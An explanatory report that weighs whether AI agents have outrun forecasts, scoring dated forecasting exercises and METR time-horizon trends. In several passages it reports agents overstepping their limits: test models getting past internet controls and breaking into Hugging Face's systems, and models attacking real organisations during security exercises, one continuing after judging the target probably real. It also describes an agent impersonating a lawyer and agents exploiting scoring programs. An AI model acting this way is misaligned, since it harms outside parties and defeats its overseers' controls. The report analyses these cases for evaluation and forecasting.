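# Have AI systems repeatedly outrun expectations in autonomy, tool use and security exploitation?

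## What counts as outrunning expectations

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) running in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Developers use agents to write software, operate websites and, in testing, attack computer networks. Some people claim that agents keep turning out more capable than forecasters, officials and their own developers expected, above all at working alone, using computers, and finding and exploiting security flaws. They often point to July 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models the company was testing got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether such an episode supports the claim depends on what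 people expected beforehand, which is often harder to establish than what the agents did.

### Agents, tools and security flaws

Suppose a bookkeeper has to check three hundred supplier invoices against a bank statement. A language model on its own can only explain how to do the job, since its only output is text. A developer can add tools, such as a program that opens files, a calculator and a web browser. The software that connects the model to these tools is called a scaffold, or harness. It gives the model instructions and a list of the tools, finds requests such as "open invoice 14" in the model's text, runs the tool, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. It may also store notes to help the model keep track of a long job. The loop runs until the model's output marks the job as finished or it reaches a spending limit.

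The same model can fail at the invoices with one scaffold and finish them with another. Any statement about what a model can do therefore holds only for particular tools, memory and budget, even if it doesn't mention them. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's abilities elicitation, and weak elicitation can make a system look less able than it is.

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". But according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the field still has no widely accepted definition, and recent work treats being an agent as a matter of degree, with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Without a shared definition, two people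 can agree on every fact and still disagree over whether a forecast that "an agent will do X by December" came true.

A cautious employer would first let the invoice agent work on copies in a sandbox, a computing environment that should keep the agent away from other systems and the open internet. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that run a model's actions, with internet access switched off for some tasks.

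Suppose the program that reads the invoices has a flaw, so that a file with a certain defect makes it open folders the user has no right to see. That flaw is a vulnerability. If the program's maker does not know about it, and so has no fix to offer, it is a zero-day. The US standards body NIST defines a *zero day attack* in its glossary as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. A doctored invoice that reliably makes the program open those folders is an exploit. A person or an agent can find a vulnerability and still fail to build an exploit for it, so a forecast about finding vulnerabilities does not cover building exploits.

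### What an expectation is, and how it can fail

The simplest kind of expectation is a numerical forecast, such as a prediction that the best agent will score 40% on a given test by the end of the year. When the year ends, we can compare the forecast with the actual score and see whether it was too low, too high or about right. How large an error must be before we can fairly call the forecast wrong depends on the range the forecaster gave, as calculated below.

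A trend line can serve as a forecast even if nobody has presented it as one. Much of the evidence about agents consists of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Suppose the horizon is one hour and the trend is for it to double every six months. The trend line then puts it at four hours a year later. A measurement of five hours is above the line, but if the test is so imprecise that the true figure could be three hours or eight, it doesn't show that agents beat the trend. A run of results above the line by more than the margin of error would show that, and so would a lasting increase in the slope. Analysts who redraw the line after each new model will always find the newest model close to it, so a fair check needs a line that was fixed at a known date. Fast progress,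 such as a doubling every six months, does not outrun expectations if the line predicted it.

Government bodies usually express their expectations in words, and readers can easily declare such a judgement refuted too soon. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) ties each term to a range of probability. "Unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "highly unlikely" 10% to 20%, and "remote chance" anything up to about 5%. If analysts call a development unlikely and it happens, they may still have judged well, since about three in ten such developments should happen. If seven or more out of ten separate "unlikely" developments happened, that would be strong evidence against their judgements, because at a true probability of 30% it would occur only about 1% of the time. Even a single "remote chance" that comes true is some evidence against the judgement. The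 guidance also separates probability from analytical confidence, which rates how sound the basis for a judgement is, so analysts can call something likely while warning that the judgement may soon change. It advises them to avoid statements such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because no outcome could contradict them.

Engineers build a fourth kind of expectation into test environments, often without noticing. For example, they assume that a machine cannot reach the internet, that agents cannot exchange messages, or that an agent will leave outsiders alone without being told to. One counterexample is enough to refute such an assumption. But the assumption depends on the network settings, the instructions and the model together, so its failure does not show which of them was at fault.

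### Capability surprises, behaviour surprises and set-up errors

A capability surprise occurs when a system does something that, according to a stated expectation, it could not yet do. For example, a panel might write in January that agents have a 5% chance of completing a certain twenty-step cyber range (a simulated computer network on which testers can score a multi-step attack) before the end of the following year, and an agent might then complete it in June.

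In a behaviour surprise, the system uses known abilities in a way nobody expected or permitted. A traveller asks an agent to get a refund from an airline, and the agent writes to the airline in the name of a lawyer who does not exist. Language models have been able to write such a letter for years, but the traveller did not foresee that the agent would send one. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, calls unsanctioned conduct of this sort "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). The term refers to the genie that grants a wish by means the wisher would have refused.

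In a set-up error, the system has more access than the people who built the test environment believed. For example, an office might test a scheduling agent on a copy of its calendar without realizing that the copy is still connected to the live mail server. The agent follows its instructions, and two hundred clients receive invitations to made-up meetings.

Researchers can test what a model tends to do separately from what it is able to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models tools that simulated dangerous capabilities, increased the pressure on the models in steps, and recorded whether they called a forbidden tool. Because the tool supplies the simulated ability, calling it reveals a tendency to use it but doesn't demonstrate any new skill.

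Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 show how this sorting applies to real cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. According to the instructions, the environment had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the exercises had left it connected. This was primarily a set-up error, and because the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, it is poor evidence of a capability surprise. In the case described in *Incident Report* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before and after release, had deliberately left the internet connection open. Agents then used it against real people and organisations,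 which nobody at the institute had asked for, so this was a behaviour surprise. AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox.

Both cases mix set-up error with surprising behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, the surprising behaviour followed a faulty prompt that implied no permitted solution existed. One of Anthropic's models continued its attack after its written reasoning had identified the target as probably real, which no network setting explains. An incident often has to be divided between the categories, and a headline count of "rogue agent" cases does not do this.

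### How forecasters keep score

A careful forecaster gives a median and a range. The result should be as likely to land above the median as below it. An 80% interval should contain the result eight times in ten, with the misses normally split evenly between the two sides. If a forecast for a test score has a median of 40% and an 80% interval from 25% to 60%, a result of 55% beats the median but is still within the interval. A result of 70% is above the interval, but that should happen one time in ten even when the interval is sound. Across ten sound forecasts on unrelated matters, three or more results would land above their intervals about 7% of the time by chance.

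The usual measure of forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it does not happen and 0.81 if it does. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) splits differences in Brier score into systematic bias, relevant information and random noise. The claim that agents outrun expectations is only about bias, because it means that people repeatedly guess too low.

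*Experts' earning forecasts*, a study of stock analysts, gives simple definitions of bias and error. Bias is the forecast minus the outcome, averaged over many cases with the plus and minus signs kept. Error is the average of the squared gap, so misses in both directions add up. One panel can therefore be less biased than another but also less accurate. Suppose one panel misses four results by +10, −10, +8 and −8 points. Its bias is zero, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is about 9 points. A second panel's forecasts are 5 points too low every time. Its typical error is smaller, at 5 points, but all four outcomes exceeded its expectations.

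Asking more people does not correct a bias they share. *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) draws on research into combining forecasts and notes that averaging reduces noise but leaves structural bias in place. If all three hundred people on a panel guess low for the same reason, their average will be consistently too low. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) therefore treats removing bias as a separate step before combining forecasts.

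Several results can exceed forecasts by chance even when the forecasts are unbiased. Suppose ten forecasts have come due and seven results were above the median forecast. If each result was equally likely to land above or below the median, and the results were independent, seven or more of the ten would land above it about 17% of the time (176 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes). Nine or more would do so about 1% of the time, and seventy or more out of a hundred about once in 25,000. Showing that AI systems have repeatedly outrun expectations therefore requires a count that includes the forecasts nobody remembers because they came out about right.

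The weak point is the assumption that forecasting errors are independent. One strong model can raise the results on ten different tests at once, and forecasters who read each other's numbers tend to err in the same direction. If the errors were perfectly correlated, all ten results would land above the median forecast half the time, just as a single result would.

### Which surprises get into the record

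Companies rarely publicize agents that behave as expected. Anthropic found its three incidents, which involved six runs, by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The six runs, about one in 23,500, made the news, and readers know the total only because Anthropic published it. At AISI the share was far higher, 10 of 122 runs, but all 122 were runs of a single hard exercise, and most used the two models that misbehaved. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the developers' disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products.

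Selection can also make the count too low. When Anthropic published, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. These cases would be missing from the count if the company had not searched its own records, and other developers may have similar cases that they have never looked for.

Memory distorts people's accounts of what they expected. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, which would lead people to understate how surprised they had been. People telling an alarming story may be tempted to do the opposite and recall that nobody saw it coming. An expectation written down beforehand avoids both problems. Anthropic's expectation was recorded in the prompt, which stated the belief that there was no internet access. AISI said only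 after the event that the agents' actions went to "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". That statement may well be accurate, and AISI's decision that it didn't need to forbid such conduct in the instructions supports it, but it carries less weight than a dated prediction would.

Finally, many of the famous cases come from tests rather than products in use, and in some of them the testers had deliberately removed protections. OpenAI ran its July tests with reduced safeguards, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that the public could not use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block misuse. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the usual filters and monitoring. Removing protections is the right way to find out the most a system can do, but it doesn't show how often the same thing would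 happen to an ordinary customer. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. This is a developer's statement about its own product, and tests with those safeguards switched off cannot confirm it.

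## Forecasts scored against results

In five exercises since 2022, people have recorded dated forecasts about AI, and the results of many are now known. The forecasters disagreed widely about how fast AI would progress, which explains much of the difference in their accuracy.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The following table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened, taken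 from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

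All three scores were well above what the participants anticipated. The low probabilities they gave the exact scores don't by themselves show poor forecasting, because a test can end in many different scores and a sensible forecaster spreads the odds among them. The olympiad result is easier to interpret. It happened despite a forecast of 2.3%, which a British intelligence analyst would call a remote chance. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts' forecast of 8.6% scored only slightly better, at 0.84.

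The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the formula's success partly to the many questions about slow-changing quantities and unlikely events.

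This is evidence that skilled people underestimated AI, but it is old and narrow. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two of the four questions were about mathematics, so one advance in mathematical reasoning could produce two misses. All four were about how well AI would answer set questions, and none involved an agent operating a computer or attacking a network.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

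At the end of 2024, many people were debating whether AI progress had hit a wall. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast where several measures of AI would stand at the end of 2025. The website AI Digest ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Three of the survey's five tests involve agents writing code or solving security problems, and a fourth involves operating a computer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the answers after the year ended.

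| Test | Type of task | Baseline | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Problems from professional security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reported faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
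| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

On RE-Bench's scale, 0 is the performance of the code the agent starts with and 1 is that of a strong human solution.

The last column gives actual progress divided by the median forecast, so that errors can be compared across tests. A ratio of 1 means that progress matched the forecast. On Cybench the median forecaster expected a rise of 27 points (from 35% to 62%) and the actual rise was 47 points, so the ratio is 47/27, or about 1.7. The geometric mean of the five ratios (the fifth root of their product) is about 1.15, which means that over the year the tests moved on average about 15% further than the median respondents expected. The geometric mean is used because it treats "twice as much as forecast" and "half as much" as errors of equal size.

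Most of that 15% comes from Cybench, the cyber test. Without it, the geometric mean of the other four ratios is about 1.04, an error of about 4%.

The baselines in the table also make the claim that AI beat the forecasts look stronger than it is. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. The organisers didn't update the reference figures until several weeks after launch, and some respondents were still basing their forecasts on a SWE-bench Verified score of 55%. With the post-o3 scores as baselines, the SWE-bench ratio drops from 0.8 to below 0.6, while the FrontierMath ratio barely changes. The mean of all five ratios falls to about 1.08. Without Cybench it is about 0.96, so outside security the forecasters, if anything, slightly overestimated progress.

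This second calculation is also imperfect, because the medians combine forecasts made before the announcement with forecasts made after it. For FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI, the median forecast before o3's announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterward was around 10% above it. The 24% score for o3 also came from OpenAI's own testing, whereas Epoch AI's tests, which settled the forecast, gave the same model 18.7%.

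A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Some had stressed how hard the problems were without extending the existing trend. Others had expected AI companies to withhold high scores, since a good result on a security test might bring unwelcome scrutiny. This second group misjudged what companies would publish, which is weak evidence of whether they underestimated the models. The test is also small, with 39 problems. The winning score was 32, and the median forecast of 62% corresponds to about 24, so the forecast missed by about eight problems.

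Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer. On Cybench, 70% of the 130 valid intervals contained the actual score of 82%, compared with about 87% of intervals containing the result on both SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. The Cybench intervals were therefore somewhat too narrow or too low, but most still included the result.

The other tests also have defects. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and kept editing afterwards, which makes scores from the start and end of the year hard to compare. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Stronger models might have done better, in which case the forecast of 1.1 was too low. All the models that Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified solved only 87% of the problems between them, so a forecast of 88% could hardly have been too low.

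The respondents were not typical of experts or the public. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Where this group's median forecast was close to the result, people who already expected rapid progress were about right, but this doesn't mean people who expected less were also right. However, respondents who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

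The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models under its Preparedness Framework. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance that the model autonomy level would do the same. Both levels rose. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median was 30% for a rise from medium to high, which also happened. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question. The Brier scores for the other three are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

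Three questions are too few to conclude much from that result. Each also depended on OpenAI's own judgement of which level a model had reached, and some respondents suspected that the company would be slow to announce a higher one. Epoch AI thinks people's bigger mistake on biological and chemical risk was doubting how much a model could help someone without expert training. But forecasters overestimated the results of a later biology trial.

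The respondents' forecasts were further off on two questions that did not involve tests. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date baseline again caused part of the error. AI Digest had supplied a figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, when the correct figure for the end of the year was nearer $6.4 billion. Even from the correct baseline, revenue grew about 4.8 times, while many respondents had assumed growth of two or three times. The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

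AI Digest repeated the exercise in January 2026 with new questions about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). That survey can't be scored until the end of the year.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third among the respondents to the 2025 survey. Her forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic on almost every test except FrontierMath, and far too low on revenue. In January 2026 she published new forecasts, including some for ten concrete tasks, two in each of five fields. She gave AI systems about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each field by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In August she scored all ten in Planned Obsolescence (2026), as of the 13th.

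Progress had been fastest in mathematics. Her easier task was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July several AI systems got full marks on the whole exam. The harder task was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By then, agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her they doubted an agent could explain such work well enough to publish it. She calls this case ambiguous but says AI progress exceeded the spirit of the forecast.

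Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and the company's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about fifty hours. Cotra counted this as matching a ten-year-old, the easier of her two game-playing tasks. AI could not yet do the harder one, which was to play the strategy game Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player with fifty hours' practice. In game design, her easier task was to make a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. She suspected that most of the AI-made games on sale had needed more human help than that, but thought that a model with a good general-purpose scaffold could probably do it. AI had clearly not achieved the harder task, ten hours of high-quality interactive fiction. A coherent four-minute video looked likely by December, and perhaps a festival-quality ten-minute film as well.

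She found progress only roughly on track in logistics, the field closest to what people mean by an agent working alone. The easier task was to organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, with invitations, food, decorations and a budget. Every component seemed to exist, but she found no documented case of an agent doing the whole job. Agents were nowhere near doing the harder task, organising a wedding for a hundred. She argues that she would have heard about the first wedding organised by an agent, because there is money in it. She expects agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgement to matter most in a project of that size.

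Cotra's overall impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count suggests a more modest result. Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of December, four among the easier tasks and one among the harder. About 60% of the period had passed by 13 August, so an even pace would have given three by then. AI had clearly succeeded at two tasks and had beaten a third forecast in spirit, if not to the letter. Cotra also thought it could probably manage the visual novel. The total is therefore between two and four, depending on whether the last two are counted, which ranges from a third slower than an even pace to a third faster. This count leaves out tasks that were nearly done.

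Two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, did much of the checking and disagreed about the birthday party. Cotra also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. However, several people whose views she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too bullish.

In January, when the longest reported time horizon at 50% success was 4 hours 49 minutes, her median forecast in Planned Obsolescence for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which implies a doubling about every five months. By early March she considered that clearly too conservative. But her range had been wide, and included a one-in-five chance that the horizon would become too long to measure accurately, with a true value of perhaps around 40 hours.

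### The expert panel on time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a larger survey on a similar question, which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, meaning the length of software task it could complete with 80% success, as measured by the testing organisation METR. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

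On 8 May, eighteen days after the survey opened and while it was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of December and was 84% of the way from the baseline to the experts' median. The experts may still be right, but only if the longest horizon grows by less than twenty minutes over the rest of the year.

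Much of this apparent error was about what existing models could already do. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, dates Mythos Preview's public announcement to 7 April and its first use inside Anthropic to 24 February. The panel could therefore have known about the model before receiving the questions, but it did not have METR's measurement. As with o3 in the AI Digest survey, the baseline was the best published result, while better models were already in use or about to appear. A forecaster who starts from such a baseline will guess too low even if they estimate the rate of progress correctly.

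The same panel's longer forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The experts expected models to go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, a little over one doubling, within about eight months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only slightly more than that, yet the median expert gave even odds that models would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The experts would need a good reason to expect such a slowdown, unless they were allowing for obstacles that hadn't appeared yet. Neither date has arrived, so these forecasts can't yet be called wrong.

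### AI 2027, a forecast ahead of events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the work of programmers at the leading company in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than humans within the year. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timing was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Lifland's own median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030. The authors accepted that such a detailed story was unlikely to come true in every part.

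The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each quantity moved in 2025 with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. A score of 100% means progress was on schedule, and 50% means it was half as fast. The overall score was about 65%.

The largest miss was in coding tests. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, although its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. AI's contribution to the speed of AI research also scored poorly, but mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level. Someone who took part in the grading, commenting on the blog Second Thoughts, also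 attributed most of the shortfall to a changed view of the level, not the rate.

The score for time horizons depends on which forecast one uses. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

The authors scored their own predictions, which could bias the result, but they didn't use the most flattering average. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They averaged by category instead because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and they considered those predictions less informative about what AI can do.

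In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate from 65% to roughly 70% to 90%. The increase doesn't show that progress accelerated, because the project had meanwhile removed some old predictions, including those on benchmarks in mid-2025, one of which was the big miss on SWE-bench. The project still considers reality somewhat slower than the scenario. It also acknowledges that the scenario seems to have been wrong about China's government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026.

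The scenario was more accurate on security. It described a model in late 2025 that was good at hacking because its makers had trained it to write code and browse the web. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original timelines, compares this in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) with Anthropic's April 2026 account of Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic described the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities as a side effect of general improvements in coding and autonomy. If that is the right comparison, the scenario was a few months early, and at least one group had described such a development a year before it happened.

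FutureSearch also traces how the forecasters revised their predictions. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median for superhuman coding moved back to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April 2026 both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, after concluding that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months rather than the five and a half they had assumed, and after seeing how well coding agents worked in practice. FutureSearch, always the more cautious, moved from 2032 to 2031. People who constantly underestimate a technology should revise in the same direction every time, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later and then earlier.

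### Direction, size and field of the errors

The direction of the forecasters' errors matched their starting views. In 2022, people with excellent general forecasting records guessed far too low. Three years later, a self-selected group that expected transformative AI within a few years was nearly right, while the forecasts in a scenario faster than most of that group expected were too high. Four of the five tests in the AI Digest survey finished above the median forecast, but if each test had even odds of doing so, at least four would finish above it 19% of the time by chance, even if the errors were independent.

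Converting the ratios into time makes them easier to compare. If progress is steady, a gain 15% larger than forecast means that the level expected after twelve months arrives after about ten and a half. For Cybench, it would have arrived after seven months, or five months early. Cotra's 30% to 50% corresponds to three or four months early. At 65% of the predicted pace, a development that *AI 2027* placed a year ahead would take eighteen and a half months, more than six months late. Since 2024, then, close observers' errors about AI capabilities have mostly been a matter of months in either direction.

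The errors also differ by field. Forecasts for mathematics were too low in 2022 and 2026 but almost exactly right in 2025. The AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated progress in fixing software faults. AI systems moderately exceeded expectations in computer use, on a test whose contents kept changing, but have not exceeded them in organising real events. The largest underestimate on any agent test was in security, but the scored evidence consists of eight competition problems and one change in a risk level that OpenAI sets for itself. Neither measures how well an agent can break into a real system.

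## Measured trends in autonomy, computer use and cyber tasks

In March 2025 METR published a trend line for the time horizons of AI agents. Extending it by eleven months gives a 50% time horizon of about three hours for the best agent of February 2026, but METR measured about twelve hours. How surprising that was depends on how METR estimates time horizons and on which of its trend lines one extends.

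### How METR calculates a time horizon

The 50% time horizon comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). The metric measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and security, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. It pays them and generally gives them the same instructions as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. The tasks are self-contained, and a program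 can check the result. Because the people have little or no background in the project, a two-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

METR then runs the agent six times on every task, using a scaffold its staff chose beforehand on a small, separate set of tasks. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task.

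The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve gives the probability of success as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. Setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h divided by 4^(1/b), so the flatter the curve, the further apart the two horizons are.

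The same runs can look like a leap or like ordinary progress, depending on whether the time horizon is measured at 50% or 80% success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces the values in METR's data file, lists horizons of 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80% for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, it lists 12.0 hours and 70 minutes. The 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold, or a doubling every two months, while the 80% horizon grew 1.4-fold, or a doubling about every five months.

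At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Three trend lines and one result

METR changed its test between the two measurements. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the agents, then measured some of the older models again.

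| Model | Release | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min |

The revision made progress look faster because it lowered older models' horizons and raised newer ones'. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old figures for the earliest models. In March 2026, METR also fixed a statistical error, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). That is why Opus 4.5 has 320 minutes (5.3 hours) in this table but 4.9 hours in the later data file.

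Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The number of doublings a trend predicts over that period is 346 divided by its doubling time in days. A doubling time of 131 days gives 2.64 doublings, which would raise Sonnet's 60 minutes to about 6.2 hours (2^2.64 ≈ 6.2).

| Doubling time | Data behind the line | Published | Horizon it gives for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (just under seven months) | 2019 to early 2025 | March 2025 | 3.2 hours |
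| 131 days | 2023 onwards | January 2026 | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 onwards | January 2026 | 14.8 hours |

Only the seven-month trend was a forecast from early 2025. METR calculated the other two at the end of the period, using models released during it. The 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6 is nearly four times the 3.2 hours that the seven-month trend predicts. The 95% confidence interval for that measurement is very wide, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, but all of it is above 3.2 hours. The starting figure is also uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its confidence interval, the seven-month trend predicts 5.6 hours, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The trend would fit only if both measurements had large errors, so it was probably too slow.

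METR's original report also suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. Only six data points supported this faster trend, but extending it gives 4.8 to 13.8 hours for February 2026, and the measurement fell within that range. The result would have surprised a reader who extended the headline trend, but not one who took the tentative trend seriously.

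By the winter of 2025–26, there was less reason to be surprised by new results. Projecting forward two and a half months from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours gives about 7 hours on the 131-day trend and about 9 on the 89-day trend, both within the interval for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they take people.

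### How firm the horizons are

A main author of the original paper shares some of that caution, writing in a note on the method's limits, published by METR (2026), that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. A good example is the starting point of the calculation above, the 59-minute horizon that the original paper reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the model completed about 60% of the tasks that take a person one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. The 59-minute figure comes from a fitted curve that has to compromise between these two results. The range from one to four hours contained only 14 tasks, so a slightly different selection could have changed the figure considerably.

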